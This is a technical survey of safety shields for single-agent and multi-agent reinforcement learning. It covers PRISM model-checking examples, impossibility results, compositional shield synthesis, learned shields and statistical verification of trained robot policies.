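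Open-policy checking tests for strong safety directly. A shield is strongly safe exactly when the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state, over all policies in the shielded model, is at most ν. Here is the three-state example in PRISM's language, with a shield that remembers whether the agent took the risk in s0:

```
mdp

module agent
  s    : [0..4] init 0;   // 3: finished safely, 4: harm
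  took : bool init false;
  [risky] s=0 -> 0.1:(s'=4) + 0.9:(s'=1)&(took'=true);
  [safe]  s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [risky] s=1 & !took -> 0.1:(s'=4) + 0.9:(s'=2);
  [safe]  s=1 -> (s'=2);
  []      s=2 -> 0.1:(s'=4) + 0.9:(s'=3);
  []      s>2 -> true;
endmodule

label "unsafe" = s=4;
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` returns 0.19, so this shield is strongly safe for a threshold of 0.2. Without the condition `!took`, the result is 0.271.

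When the threshold is 0, the classical shield has both properties. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP on which no shield has both.

The proof uses a threshold of 0.5 and a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right room. In each room, the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one room has a total probability of harm of 0.5, which is acceptable, but choosing it in both rooms raises the probability to 1.

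Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield also interferes with the acceptable policy that causes harm only on the left, so it is not strongly permissive. A strongly permissive shield must therefore permit the harmful action in the left room and, for the same reason, in the right room. But then it permits the policy that always causes harm, so it is not strongly safe.

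The correct decision depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which the shield cannot observe in a single run.

The same argument works for other thresholds if the first step can also end the run. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The first step leads to each room with probability x, directly to harm with probability ν − x, and otherwise to a safe end. Choosing harm in one room makes the total probability of harm exactly ν, and choosing it in both makes it ν + x.

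### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield cannot observe the paths that a run did not take, so it has to assume how the agent would act on them. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it would act as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of extra risk. At each step it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raises the minimum probability of harm, multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. It permits the choice if the total stays within ν minus the minimum probability of harm from the initial state. In the three-state example this margin is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The risky action in s0 adds 0.09, so the shield permits it. The risky action in s1 would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

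This works because all the risk lies along one path. In the two-room example, each harmful action adds 0.5, which equals the margin. The optimistic shield permits the harmful action in the left room in some runs and the one in the right room in others, so the agent always causes harm. The shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, meaning that the choices along any single path could belong to a safe policy.

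The pessimistic shield tracks how much the agent's caution has reduced the maximum probability of harm. In the three-state example, this maximum is 0.271, and the shield permits only the safest actions until the agent has reduced it by at least 0.071. The risky action in s0 does not reduce the maximum, so the shield blocks that action. The safe action reduces the maximum by 0.081, after which the agent may take the risk in s1.

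This shield is strongly safe, but it rejects a policy that takes its only risk in s0, even though that policy's probability of harm is also 0.19. In the two-room example, the shield permits no harmful action.

A strongly safe shield can often permit more policies and stay safe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated if permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. In an example with two rooms, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only in the left room, another only in the right room, and a third in both rooms with probability at most 0.5 in each. None of the three is best for every agent. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

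### Adding permissions one at a time

One procedure builds safe shields step by step and gets closer to a saturated one. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a list of choices that an agent has proposed, for example from a log file. Each entry consists of a choice and the history that led to it. The procedure provisionally permits the choice, computes the probability of harm under the worst policy that the shield would now permit, and keeps the permission only if that probability is at most ν.

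The computation works backwards from the longest histories in the list. At each history, it takes the highest probability of harm among the permitted choices. When a run leaves the listed histories, the computation uses the minimum probability of harm, because the shield then permits only the safest actions. PRISM computes the same kind of maximum, but here the model's states are histories.

If the log for the two rooms lists the left room's harmful action first, the procedure keeps the permission because the worst permitted policy causes harm with probability 0.5. Adding the right room's harmful action would raise the probability to 1, so the procedure rejects it. If the order were reversed, the procedure would permit the action on the right instead. Because early permissions can use up the allowed risk and so block later ones, Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log with another shield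 first.

An agent can also use such a shield while the shield is still being built. When the agent proposes a new risky choice, the online version of the shield blocks it, tests it after the episode, and may permit it from the next episode on.

Testing the choice immediately is unsafe, though it would seem more convenient. Suppose the shield for the two rooms permits nothing harmful at the start. In a run that goes left, it would test the action on the left, find a worst case of 0.5 and permit it. In a run that goes right, it would do the same for the action on the right. Each updated shield is safe, but the agent causes harm in every run.

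### How the constructed shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery 5×3 corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management task in which the battery may run out. The models ranged from 15 to about 87,000 states. Each task was tested with three thresholds and three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one that preferred safe choices and one that chose at random. They built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour.

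They measured the probability of harm and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged, both over the first 50 steps. They computed both with a model checker for most shields, but for the online and optimistic shields they averaged three simulations of a million steps each.

In every task some policy could avoid harm entirely. The original rule of Jansen and colleagues then blocks all risky actions, because no positive number times δ is at most 0. The comparison therefore also included an additive version, which limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. These are the results for the greedy agent with a threshold of 0.2:

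| Task | Harm, no shield | Unchanged, classical | Harm, additive | Unchanged, additive | Harm, offline | Unchanged, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 73.5% | 0.125 | 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.097 | 90.8% |
| Drone, small grid | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Drone, large grid | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139 | 91.5% | 0.200 | 74.3% |

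The classical shield prevented all harm but left the greedy agent little freedom on the grids. The additive shield often either permitted everything or behaved like the classical one. It broke the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and threshold, whereas the offline shield never broke it. On the large drone grid, the additive shield happened to interfere less while staying below the threshold, but this isn't guaranteed with another agent. The offline shield's guarantee comes from the check during construction, and the experiments mainly show how much freedom the shield leaves.

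The online shield was usually almost as permissive as the offline one. The pessimistic shield was barely more permissive than the classical shield, and the optimistic shield sometimes gave almost no protection. In the corridor, the random agent's probability of harm was 0.733 without a shield and 0.731 with the optimistic shield at a threshold of 0.05.

Constructed shields need a lot of data because they permit a choice only after a particular history. With the random agent on the small drone grid, the offline shield left 72.2% of choices unchanged, no more than the classical shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history. A version that uses only the current state left 81.2% unchanged at a threshold of 0.2. For the greedy agent on the same grid, however, ignoring history reduced the share from 65.6% to 23.9%.

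The shields ran fast enough for these tasks. Even the slowest processed about 700 queries per second, including simulation time, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Letting the agent divide up the risk

A shield can also get around the impossibility theorem by making the agent reveal more about its plans. In the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, every state has a "safety level", the highest probability of harm that the agent may still cause from there. The level starts at the threshold. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a level for each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current level, and each level must be at least the minimum risk in its state.

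In the three-state example, the agent starts with a level of 0.2. If it takes the risky action in s0, its level q in s1 must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.2, so q is at most about 0.111. The risky action in s1 needs a level of 0.19, so the agent cannot choose it with certainty. It can choose it with probability at most about 0.12, the value that uses up the remaining risk. If the agent takes the safe action in s0, it keeps the level of 0.2 and may take the risky action in s1.

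With two rooms, the agent must divide its level of 0.5 before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. This assignment determines what the shield may permit in each room. It does not contradict the theorem, because the shields that Heck and colleagues consider use only the history and the current choice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this enlarged model meets the threshold. They also prove that, if the minimum risks are exact, the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original model. In practice the shield uses upper bounds on the minimum risks, which interval iteration can provide.

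Their tests used thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05 in six environments, including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for learning under constraints. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially when the shortest route passed close to lava. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models with uncertain transition probabilities, which makes it suitable for models learned from data.

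Some recent shields don't need a complete model, but their guarantees are weaker. *ProSh* (2025) also attaches a risk budget to each state, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This made training considerably safer in the paper's navigation tests, but the learned estimate doesn't give an upper bound on the probability of harm.

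*RECREG* (2026) tracks risk more simply, by giving each time step its own risk budget. The budgets add up to at most the threshold. For example, the budgets 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on never add up to more than 0.2. The probability of harm at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, so it stays within the threshold. The proof also requires a backup policy that meets the threshold from every starting state.

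### Several agents with one risk limit

Heck and colleagues treat a single decision-maker, so applying their results to a team is an inference. Strong safety for a team still means that the maximum probability of harm is at most ν, now computed in the product of the environment and all the shields. If PRISM's maximum over complete-information schedulers is at most ν, then so is the probability of harm for every team that cannot communicate. The impossibility theorem also applies, because a single decision-maker is equivalent to a team in which only one robot has any choice.

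Local shields cannot track the team's accumulated risk, because each one has no record of whether the other robot has already taken a risk. Suppose each of two robots can take one optional risk that causes harm with probability 0.15, and the threshold for the team is 0.2. One risk is acceptable, but taking both raises the probability of harm to 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. A central shield could permit whichever robot tries to take the risk first and then block the other. With local shields, the designer has to assign the permission to one robot in advance, and the other robot remains blocked even if the first never uses it.

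Safety levels have the same problem. The level depends on the state of the whole team, so a robot that cannot see the others may not know which level applies.

Fixed budgets like those in *RECREG* are easier to distribute. If all robots move in step, the designer can give each robot a budget for each step so that all the budgets add up to at most ν. The shields don't need to communicate, but each must limit the harm that its robot's action could add, whatever the other shields permit. This is difficult for collisions, which depend on both robots' moves.

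A designer could also adapt the step-by-step construction by starting with cautious local shields, such as those that Yang and Yoshida generate, and adding one local permission at a time. After each addition, the designer would recompute the maximum probability of harm for the whole team and keep the permission only if that maximum stayed within ν.

This would take a full run of the model checker for every permission. It would also reject some harmless permissions, because the complete-information maximum can overestimate the probability of harm. If the designer updated the shields between episodes, every robot would need its new shield before the next episode began. If a robot missed an update, the team would be using a combination of shields that nobody had checked.

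## Shields proved safe while they are built

A designer who accepts no risk can often skip the model-checking step. Shield synthesis algorithms build the shield from a model and a safety specification, and a theorem about the algorithm guarantees that every policy under the resulting shield is safe. Yang and Yoshida give no such theorem for their compiler, so they need the PRISM run to guarantee that their shields are safe.

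### The winning region

Synthesis treats safety as a game. The team picks a joint action, and the environment then picks any outcome with positive probability. A state is winning if, starting there, the team can avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment picks. Melcer and colleagues give a standard algorithm that finds these states by elimination. It starts with the set of unsafe states, adds any state where every joint action could lead into the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits a joint action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

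For example, a robot drives towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it changes its speed by at most one and then moves that many cells. In the first round, the algorithm eliminates the three states in which the robot crashes even if it brakes: speed 2 with no free cells ahead, speed 3 with none, and speed 3 with one. The second round eliminates speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with none. The third round eliminates no more states. The shield therefore forbids accelerating from speed 2 to speed 3 with three free cells ahead, because the robot would use all three cells and crash at the next step even if it braked.

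Every permitted action leads only to winning states, and every winning state has at least one permitted action, so a run that starts in the winning region never leaves it. This proof of safety does not depend on the policy. For a single shield that sees the whole state, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* restates the known result that this shield is the most permissive safe one, meaning that no safe shield permits an action it forbids.

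PRISM's graph search for states with a minimum probability of 0 follows the same elimination steps as synthesis. Synthesis and model checking therefore use much the same mathematics here, and differ mainly in when they apply it and to which model.

### How fast the joint model grows

With 16 cells and five actions per robot, the numbers for a whole team are as follows:

| Robots | Combinations of positions | Joint actions | State-action pairs |
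|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 25 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 125 | 512,000 |
| 10 | about 1.1 trillion | 9,765,625 | about 1.07 × 10¹⁹ |

A model checker can easily handle two or three robots. For ten, storing one eight-byte number per state would take 8.8 terabytes, and a program that processed a billion state-action pairs per second would need about 340 years for a single sweep. Including the shields' memories would multiply both figures. Compact symbolic representations sometimes reduce these requirements greatly, but they cannot be relied on to reduce them enough for ten robots.

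A central shield has the same problem, since its algorithm also works on the joint model. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce the model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, so a shield against collisions may need only the distance between two robots. They also propose factored shields, each covering part of the joint state space and only the robots currently in it. Robots join and leave these shields as they move. In tests on six benchmark problems, central and factored shields both kept the agents safe, and factored shields scaled better with the number of agents.

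A factored shield still coordinates the robots in its area, so they have to communicate. The saving also disappears if most of the team gathers in one place.

### Splitting a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into local ones that work without communication. As with all local shields, every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe. Each shield must also be able to compute its next internal state without knowing what the other agents did.

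The algorithm handles each state of the central shield separately. It starts with one safe joint action, then tries to add individual actions one at a time. In the three-cell corridor, it might start with (stay, stay). Permitting A to move right adds only (right, stay), which is safe, so the algorithm accepts the move. Permitting B to move left would then add (stay, left), which is safe, and (right, left), which is not, so the algorithm rejects the move. If it had tried B's move first, B would be allowed to move instead of A. The algorithm also rejects an action that would leave an agent unable to determine the shield's next state.

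The paper proves that the local shields enforce everything the central shield enforces. The local shields were also nearly as permissive as the central one in a test with two robots on grid maps of up to 10 by 23 cells. On average, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the local shields allowed 22.07. This average includes many states in which the robots are far apart and need no restriction, so the loss is larger where they meet. Building the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. One shield served all four maps because it used only the robots' relative positions, but it had 71,130 states before duplicate and unreachable states were removed.

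This method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. Without that assumption, an agent may confuse two states, and its shield may permit only the actions that are allowed in both. The 2024 algorithm of Melcer and colleagues therefore makes the choices for all states together. For each state it lists the largest safe combinations of individual action sets, and it passes three kinds of constraint to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions:

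- The solver selects one combination for every state.
- If the selected combination for a state excludes an action for some agent, that agent's shield forbids the action after every observation the agent could receive in that state.
- After every observation, each agent has at least one permitted action left.

The third constraint rules out the empty intersections that probably caused the failures of Yang and Yoshida's more permissive shield.

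The hardest tests used two robots that had to move at every step and could see only adjacent cells, unless they switched on a flashlight that then needed several steps to recharge. The 2022 method and a simpler version of the new one both failed here, while the SAT method found shields. Letting each shield remember earlier observations made the problem much larger:

| Grid | Remembered observations | SAT variables | Time to split the shield |
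|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 6×6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3.0 seconds |
| 6×6 | 2 | 25,841,806 | 273 seconds |
| 10×10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10×10 | 1 | 5,763,840 | 52.9 seconds |

Finding local shields under partial observation is undecidable in general. The algorithm always stops, but it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists. This error doesn't compromise safety, because it leaves the designer with no shield rather than an unsafe one.

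Both methods need the central shield first, so neither avoids the growth of the joint model. Researchers are still working on the problem of large models even for single agents. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) break one agent's model into connected parts and build the shields for these parts in parallel.

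### Promises in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, shows how to shield several agents without building the joint shield. Each local shield is computed in a small model that contains only what its agent observes, and agents can rely on guarantees from one another.

The main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because if the car behind hits it, both are damaged and stop, and it can no longer control the distance ahead. Each car therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it, and the shield of the car behind ensures this.

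The general proof rule is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. Let φᵢ be the promise of agent i:

For each i from 1 to n, agent i's local shield guarantees φᵢ, assuming φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁.

Therefore all the local shields together guarantee φ₁, …, φₙ.

Agent 1's guarantee rests on no assumptions, so it holds unconditionally. Agent 2's guarantee depends only on agent 1's, so it holds too, and so on up to agent n. The rule also requires the shields to allow at least one joint action in every state. Because agents observe only part of the state, an observation counts as safe only if every state that could produce it is safe.

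The order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose each corridor robot guarantees that there will be no collision, and may assume the other's guarantee. In a model without collisions no move is dangerous, so both shields permit moving to the middle, and the robots can collide. With a fixed order, A could guarantee that it stays in the left cell, which requires no assumption about B. B's shield can rely on this guarantee and only has to keep B out of the left cell.

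Local shields took much less time to compute than central ones. With three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local one three seconds. For the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use copies of it. They also tested a chemical plant with ten production units, where all but the first three relied on units earlier in the order not running empty. The local shields for the plant took less than a second.

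These times don't include the designer's work of finding promises that are strong enough to help the other agents and weak enough to keep, which the paper calls "an art". Cars in a line also suit the method unusually well, because each interacts only with its neighbours and all need the same shield.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some tasks have no natural order. In a routing task called Connector, each agent can promise that its reserved route will stay clear only if the other agent keeps off it. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow such mutual dependence by checking all the promises at once. They call a list with one promise per agent a contract.

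The algorithm combines the environment with one small automaton per promise, which records whether the agent has broken it. In this product it computes the largest set W of states such that, for every state in W:

- no agent has broken its promise, and
- there are non-empty action sets U₁, …, Uₙ for which every possible outcome of every joint action in U₁ × … × Uₙ is again in W.

The algorithm certifies a contract if the promises together imply the team's safety specification and the initial state is in W.

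The proof isn't circular because it uses induction over time steps. If all promises hold now, they all still hold after any combination of permitted actions. No agent's next step depends on an unproved assumption about what another agent will do in the same step. For the corridor robots above, the sets {stay, right} and {stay, left} would fail the test because together they allow the joint action that causes a collision.

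The shields can be used without communication only if each agent can work out its own set of actions from the active contract and its own observations. The paper states this as a condition separate from certification, and agents with very limited vision may not meet it.

The tests covered six environments, and in three of them no ordinary set of independent local shields could enforce the specification. Before training, the program tries many contracts and keeps those it can certify. It kept 22 of 12,001 candidates for a line of cars, and 390 of 4,097 for a task in which two agents gather food together. During training, a selection rule switches between certified contracts to find one that earns more reward. Training with one common algorithm took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours, about as long as with ordinary shields, but this excludes the time spent building the contract library, which the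 paper does not report.

That omission matters because the product again contains the whole joint state. The standard test environments had only two or three controlled agents, and the line of cars had three, with speeds from 0 to 2. Contracts let agents do more than independent shields would, but they do not solve the problem of scale, which ordered promises solve when the task has a suitable order.

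### What a separate check can add

A theorem about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it or in the files the program reads. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their environment models, "each containing subtle but serious bugs", before they had correct ones. In their 2024 paper, they also warn of bugs in synthesis tools and recommend redundant safety systems.

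An engineer can detect many programming errors without repeating the synthesis. The synthesis program can export its winning region along with the shield, and a small independent checker can go through the states once. The checker confirms that the region contains the initial state and no unsafe states, and that each state in it has at least one permitted joint action and none that could lead outside the region. If these checks pass, the shield is safe in that model, even if the synthesis program has errors. Running PRISM on the finished product tests the same thing, and also covers the translation into local shields if the modeller builds the product from the files that the robots will load.

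For large teams, the engineer can apply such a check to each local shield and its guarantee, because these models are small. Extending the local guarantees to the whole team still depends on the theorem. Checking the full product model for two or three agents may uncover errors in shared code, but it doesn't prove anything about a team of ten.

A probabilistic check adds more when complete safety is impossible. Suppose the robot driving towards the wall has brakes that fail with probability 10⁻⁶ at each use, leaving its speed unchanged. In the safety game, the environment can make the brakes fail every time, so every moving state is losing and synthesis can only produce a shield that keeps the robot at a standstill. Brakes that failed half the time would give the same result, but a probabilistic model checker can distinguish the two cases. If the robot starts braking at speed 1 with two free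 cells ahead, it crashes only if the brakes fail three times in a row. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁸ with the good brakes and 0.125 with the bad ones. The designer can then consider a shield with a nonzero threshold.

The same applies when the SAT method finds no local shields. It then returns only "fail", whereas PRISM can compute how often an incomplete shield would run out of safe actions.

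The theorem covers only the designer's specification, which a shield may satisfy by making every robot stand still. In the 6×6 flashlight task with a recharge time of five steps, the SAT method produced safe shields with zero, one and two remembered observations. With these shields, robots starting at random positions earned average returns of −20.6, 56.0 and 67.1, respectively, so the first shield was nearly useless. Querying the maximum probability of reaching the goal can reveal such a shield before anyone trains a policy, as it would for the Oxford study's P₁.

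### What the check cannot add

If PRISM analyses the same model that the synthesis program used, it repeats that model's errors. Suppose that braking always reduces the robot's speed by one in the model, but on a real wet floor it sometimes has no effect. The synthesized shield will permit the robot to approach the wall at speed 3, and PRISM will report a maximum crash probability of 0, but the real robot may still crash.

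Melcer and colleagues give the conditions under which a guarantee proved on a simplified model also holds for a more detailed one. Every possible starting state, transition and observation in the detailed model must have a counterpart in the simplified one, and every unsafe state must remain unsafe. This suggests a test independent of the synthesis program, in which an engineer records runs in a simulator or on real robots and checks that the model allows each recorded transition. A single forbidden transition shows that the model is wrong, but the test cannot prove it correct, however many transitions pass. Having a second person write the PRISM model from the original requirements would also help, since two people are less likely to forget the same thing.

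### Shields learned without a model

Sometimes there is no model to get wrong. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train local shields from experience, and the only information about safety is a signal whenever the agents violate it. Each agent i has a neural network that gives every action aᵢ in state s a score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and its shield permits actions with a score above 0.5. During training, the program combines the scores into one prediction for the joint action a:

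F(s, a) = max { D(s, a), min over i of Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) }

Training adjusts the networks so that F approaches 1 for safe joint actions and 0 for unsafe ones. If F is 0, at least one agent's score must be 0, so at least one shield blocks its part of the unsafe joint action. The extra network D handles safe joint actions that one of the shields blocks. In the corridor, if A has the right of way, B's shield blocks "left" even though (stay, left) is safe, and D can supply the correct value of 1.

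The theorem holds only if the networks have learned F correctly, and nothing guarantees that they have. In ten training runs for each of three layouts, one on a grid and two in a simulated kitchen, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero, but the agents had to violate the specification to learn it.

The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action. Melcer and colleagues call a state without one a deadlock state. The shield cannot signal a failure there, because the program scales the scores so that each agent's best action always gets a 1. The shield also checks only whether an action violates safety immediately, so even a perfectly trained shield would let the robot near the wall accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3 with three free cells ahead, and would then have to permit the crash. Melcer and colleagues suggest training the networks to treat actions that lead to deadlock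 states as unsafe, but leave this to future work.

Open-policy checking suits a learned shield well if a model of the task exists and is small enough. The engineer pauses training, lists the actions the networks permit in each state and builds the product from this list. PRISM can then compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any policy. The check also covers states the agents never visited during training. If training resumes, the list is out of date and the engineer has to run the check again.

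## Testing particular policies instead of all policies

An engineer with a finished team of robots may only need to know how often those robots will collide or run out of safe actions, not a result for every policy that the shields permit. Fixing the robots' policies turns the MDP into a Markov chain with a single probability for each event. A program can compute that probability exactly or estimate it from simulated runs, as Yang and Yoshida did for their random and Q-learning robots.

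### One value inside the range

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the team chooses joint action a in state s. The Markov chain then moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s, s′) = Σ over a of π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

If the robots choose independently, π(a | s) is the product of their individual probabilities. The state must now also include any memory the policies use.

Suppose a trained team in the earlier model with three permitted actions chooses a with probability 0.7, b with probability 0.1 and c (waiting) with probability 0.2. In each step, the shield fails with probability 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.071, and the team stays where it is with probability 0.2. The total probability of failure is therefore 0.071 / 0.8, or about 0.089.

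| Event | Open-policy minimum | This team | Open-policy maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 0.894 | 0.90 |
| Shield failure | 0 | 0.089 | 0.15 |
| Unsafe state | 0 | 0.0175 | 0.02 |

The team's values lie between the bounds because its policy is one the bounds cover. This holds only if both analyses use the same model, with the same shields, starting state and fallback.

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) ran both analyses on a model of sepsis treatment derived from about 17,000 patient records. Over all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. A trained neural network reached the maximum. Few trained policies will do that, and this one had unusual help. It first learned to imitate the best scheduler, and during further training a shield replaced every action that was not optimal.

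Policies for the same task can also lie at opposite ends of the range. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a taxi. All six networks written for a two-job task complete both jobs with probability 1. Along the way, four of them never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel, while the other two do so with probability 1. Testing only one network would therefore have given a risk of either 0 or 1, depending on which one was tested.

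### Early work with abstract models

Teams of learning robots usually have too many states for a model checker, so early work on them used simplified models. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. In its example, two robots patrol six rooms of a nuclear plant. The robots must visit each room three times without draining their batteries, and one room is highly radioactive.

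The abstract model kept only the rooms, the number of visits, the battery use and the radiation risk. PRISM searched it for a joint policy that met all the limits, including a total radiation risk of at most 0.20. The robots then learned in a more detailed simulator, but only within that policy. Over 200 training episodes they never exceeded the risk limit. Unconstrained robots needed more than 150 episodes before they reliably finished the patrol, and their final policy broke the battery limit.

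Riley and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the abstract model and may not hold if that model omits something important. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) later added ways to handle two problems: when the first model proved inaccurate, the robots could reuse what they had learned, and when the environment changed, the constraints could be adapted.

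In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) generated the abstract model automatically. In their test, three agents collected flags in a building with surveillance cameras. The full model had about 820 million states. The researchers generated 1,000 joint policies in the abstract model and checked each with Storm. Only one policy met all the requirements, which included a capture probability below 0.15 for the first agent and below 0.3 for each of the others.

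The agents then trained under a shield that blocked any departure from this abstract policy. The shield was off in the final tests, which comprised 10,000 runs for each of five trained teams:

| Agent | Capture probability, Storm | Capture rate, tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.052 |

Storm's figures are higher because the abstract model assumed that every camera had a direct view, but the real agents could learn to stay partly hidden as they passed. This pessimistic model suits a safety requirement but forecasts poorly. With the shield off, nothing forces the agents to keep to the checked policy, so the evidence for their behaviour after training comes from the test runs. Training without the shield gave similar final capture rates, but the agents left the permitted policy in 61% of training episodes.

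### Model-checking the trained network itself

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that checks a trained network without simplifying it. The tool starts in the initial state, gets an action from the network and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state and passes the finished Markov chain to Storm.

How much this shrinks the model depends on the policy. In a taxi task, the chain had 252 states instead of 8,576. In a task where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10×10 grid, states fell only from 1.08 million to 1 million, but transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million. That was enough for Storm to finish on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which was too little for the full MDP. A 12×12 grid was too large even with the policy fixed. Most of the time went into building the chain, which took 52 minutes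 on the 10×10 grid, while the check took under four.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended the tool to teams whose members move one at a time. A variable in the model records whose turn it is, and the program queries that agent's network. For three trained agents collecting coins on a 4×4 grid, the collision probability was 0.36. The chain had only 199 states, and the whole analysis took 47 seconds.

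In another task from that paper, each agent repeatedly chose between two gambles. The full MDP had about 100 million states with 23 agents and was too large with any more, whereas the fixed-policy method handled more than 100 agents. This comparison overstates how well the method scales, because the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states and 100 transitions, so no randomness was left in it. The method timed out after 24 hours on a full battle between two Pokémon, where chance plays a large part.

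The analysis also has to reproduce the deployed policy exactly, and there are two easy ways to get this wrong:

- If the network prefers an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. A shielded robot would more likely take the permitted action with the highest score.
- The turn-based version replaces a random policy with one that always takes the most probable action. For the team in the first table, that means always choosing a, which gives a failure probability of 0.08 instead of 0.089. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, provide a method for random policies.

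Policies with long memories are harder still, because a recurrent network carries a list of real numbers from step to step, and adding that list to the state can make the chain enormous. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) names recurrent policies and multi-agent teams as two open problems. The most mature tools it reviews check single decisions, such as whether a network ever drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A working shield already blocks such actions, so a shielded team mainly needs analysis of whole runs, and the survey finds no standard benchmarks for that.

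### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Simulation doesn't require building the state space, so it works with recurrent networks, simulators whose code nobody can translate into PRISM, and real robots. Statistical model checking does this systematically. A program simulates runs, checks the property on each one, estimates the probability that the property holds, and calculates how far that estimate may be from the true probability.

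Suppose a team completes 10,000 independent runs without a collision. If its true collision probability per run is p, the chance of seeing no collisions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 0.05 when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 in 10,000. A single collision would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. The team would need about three million runs without a collision to lower the limit to one in a million.

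The limit applies only to the tested policy and to the distribution of starting states in the simulator. Suppose the robots always collide if they start face to face in a narrow aisle. If the simulator produces this start once in 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no collisions in 10,000 runs. But the robots will collide in at least 1% of runs in the real warehouse if this start occurs there once in 100 runs, which is more than 30 times the limit.

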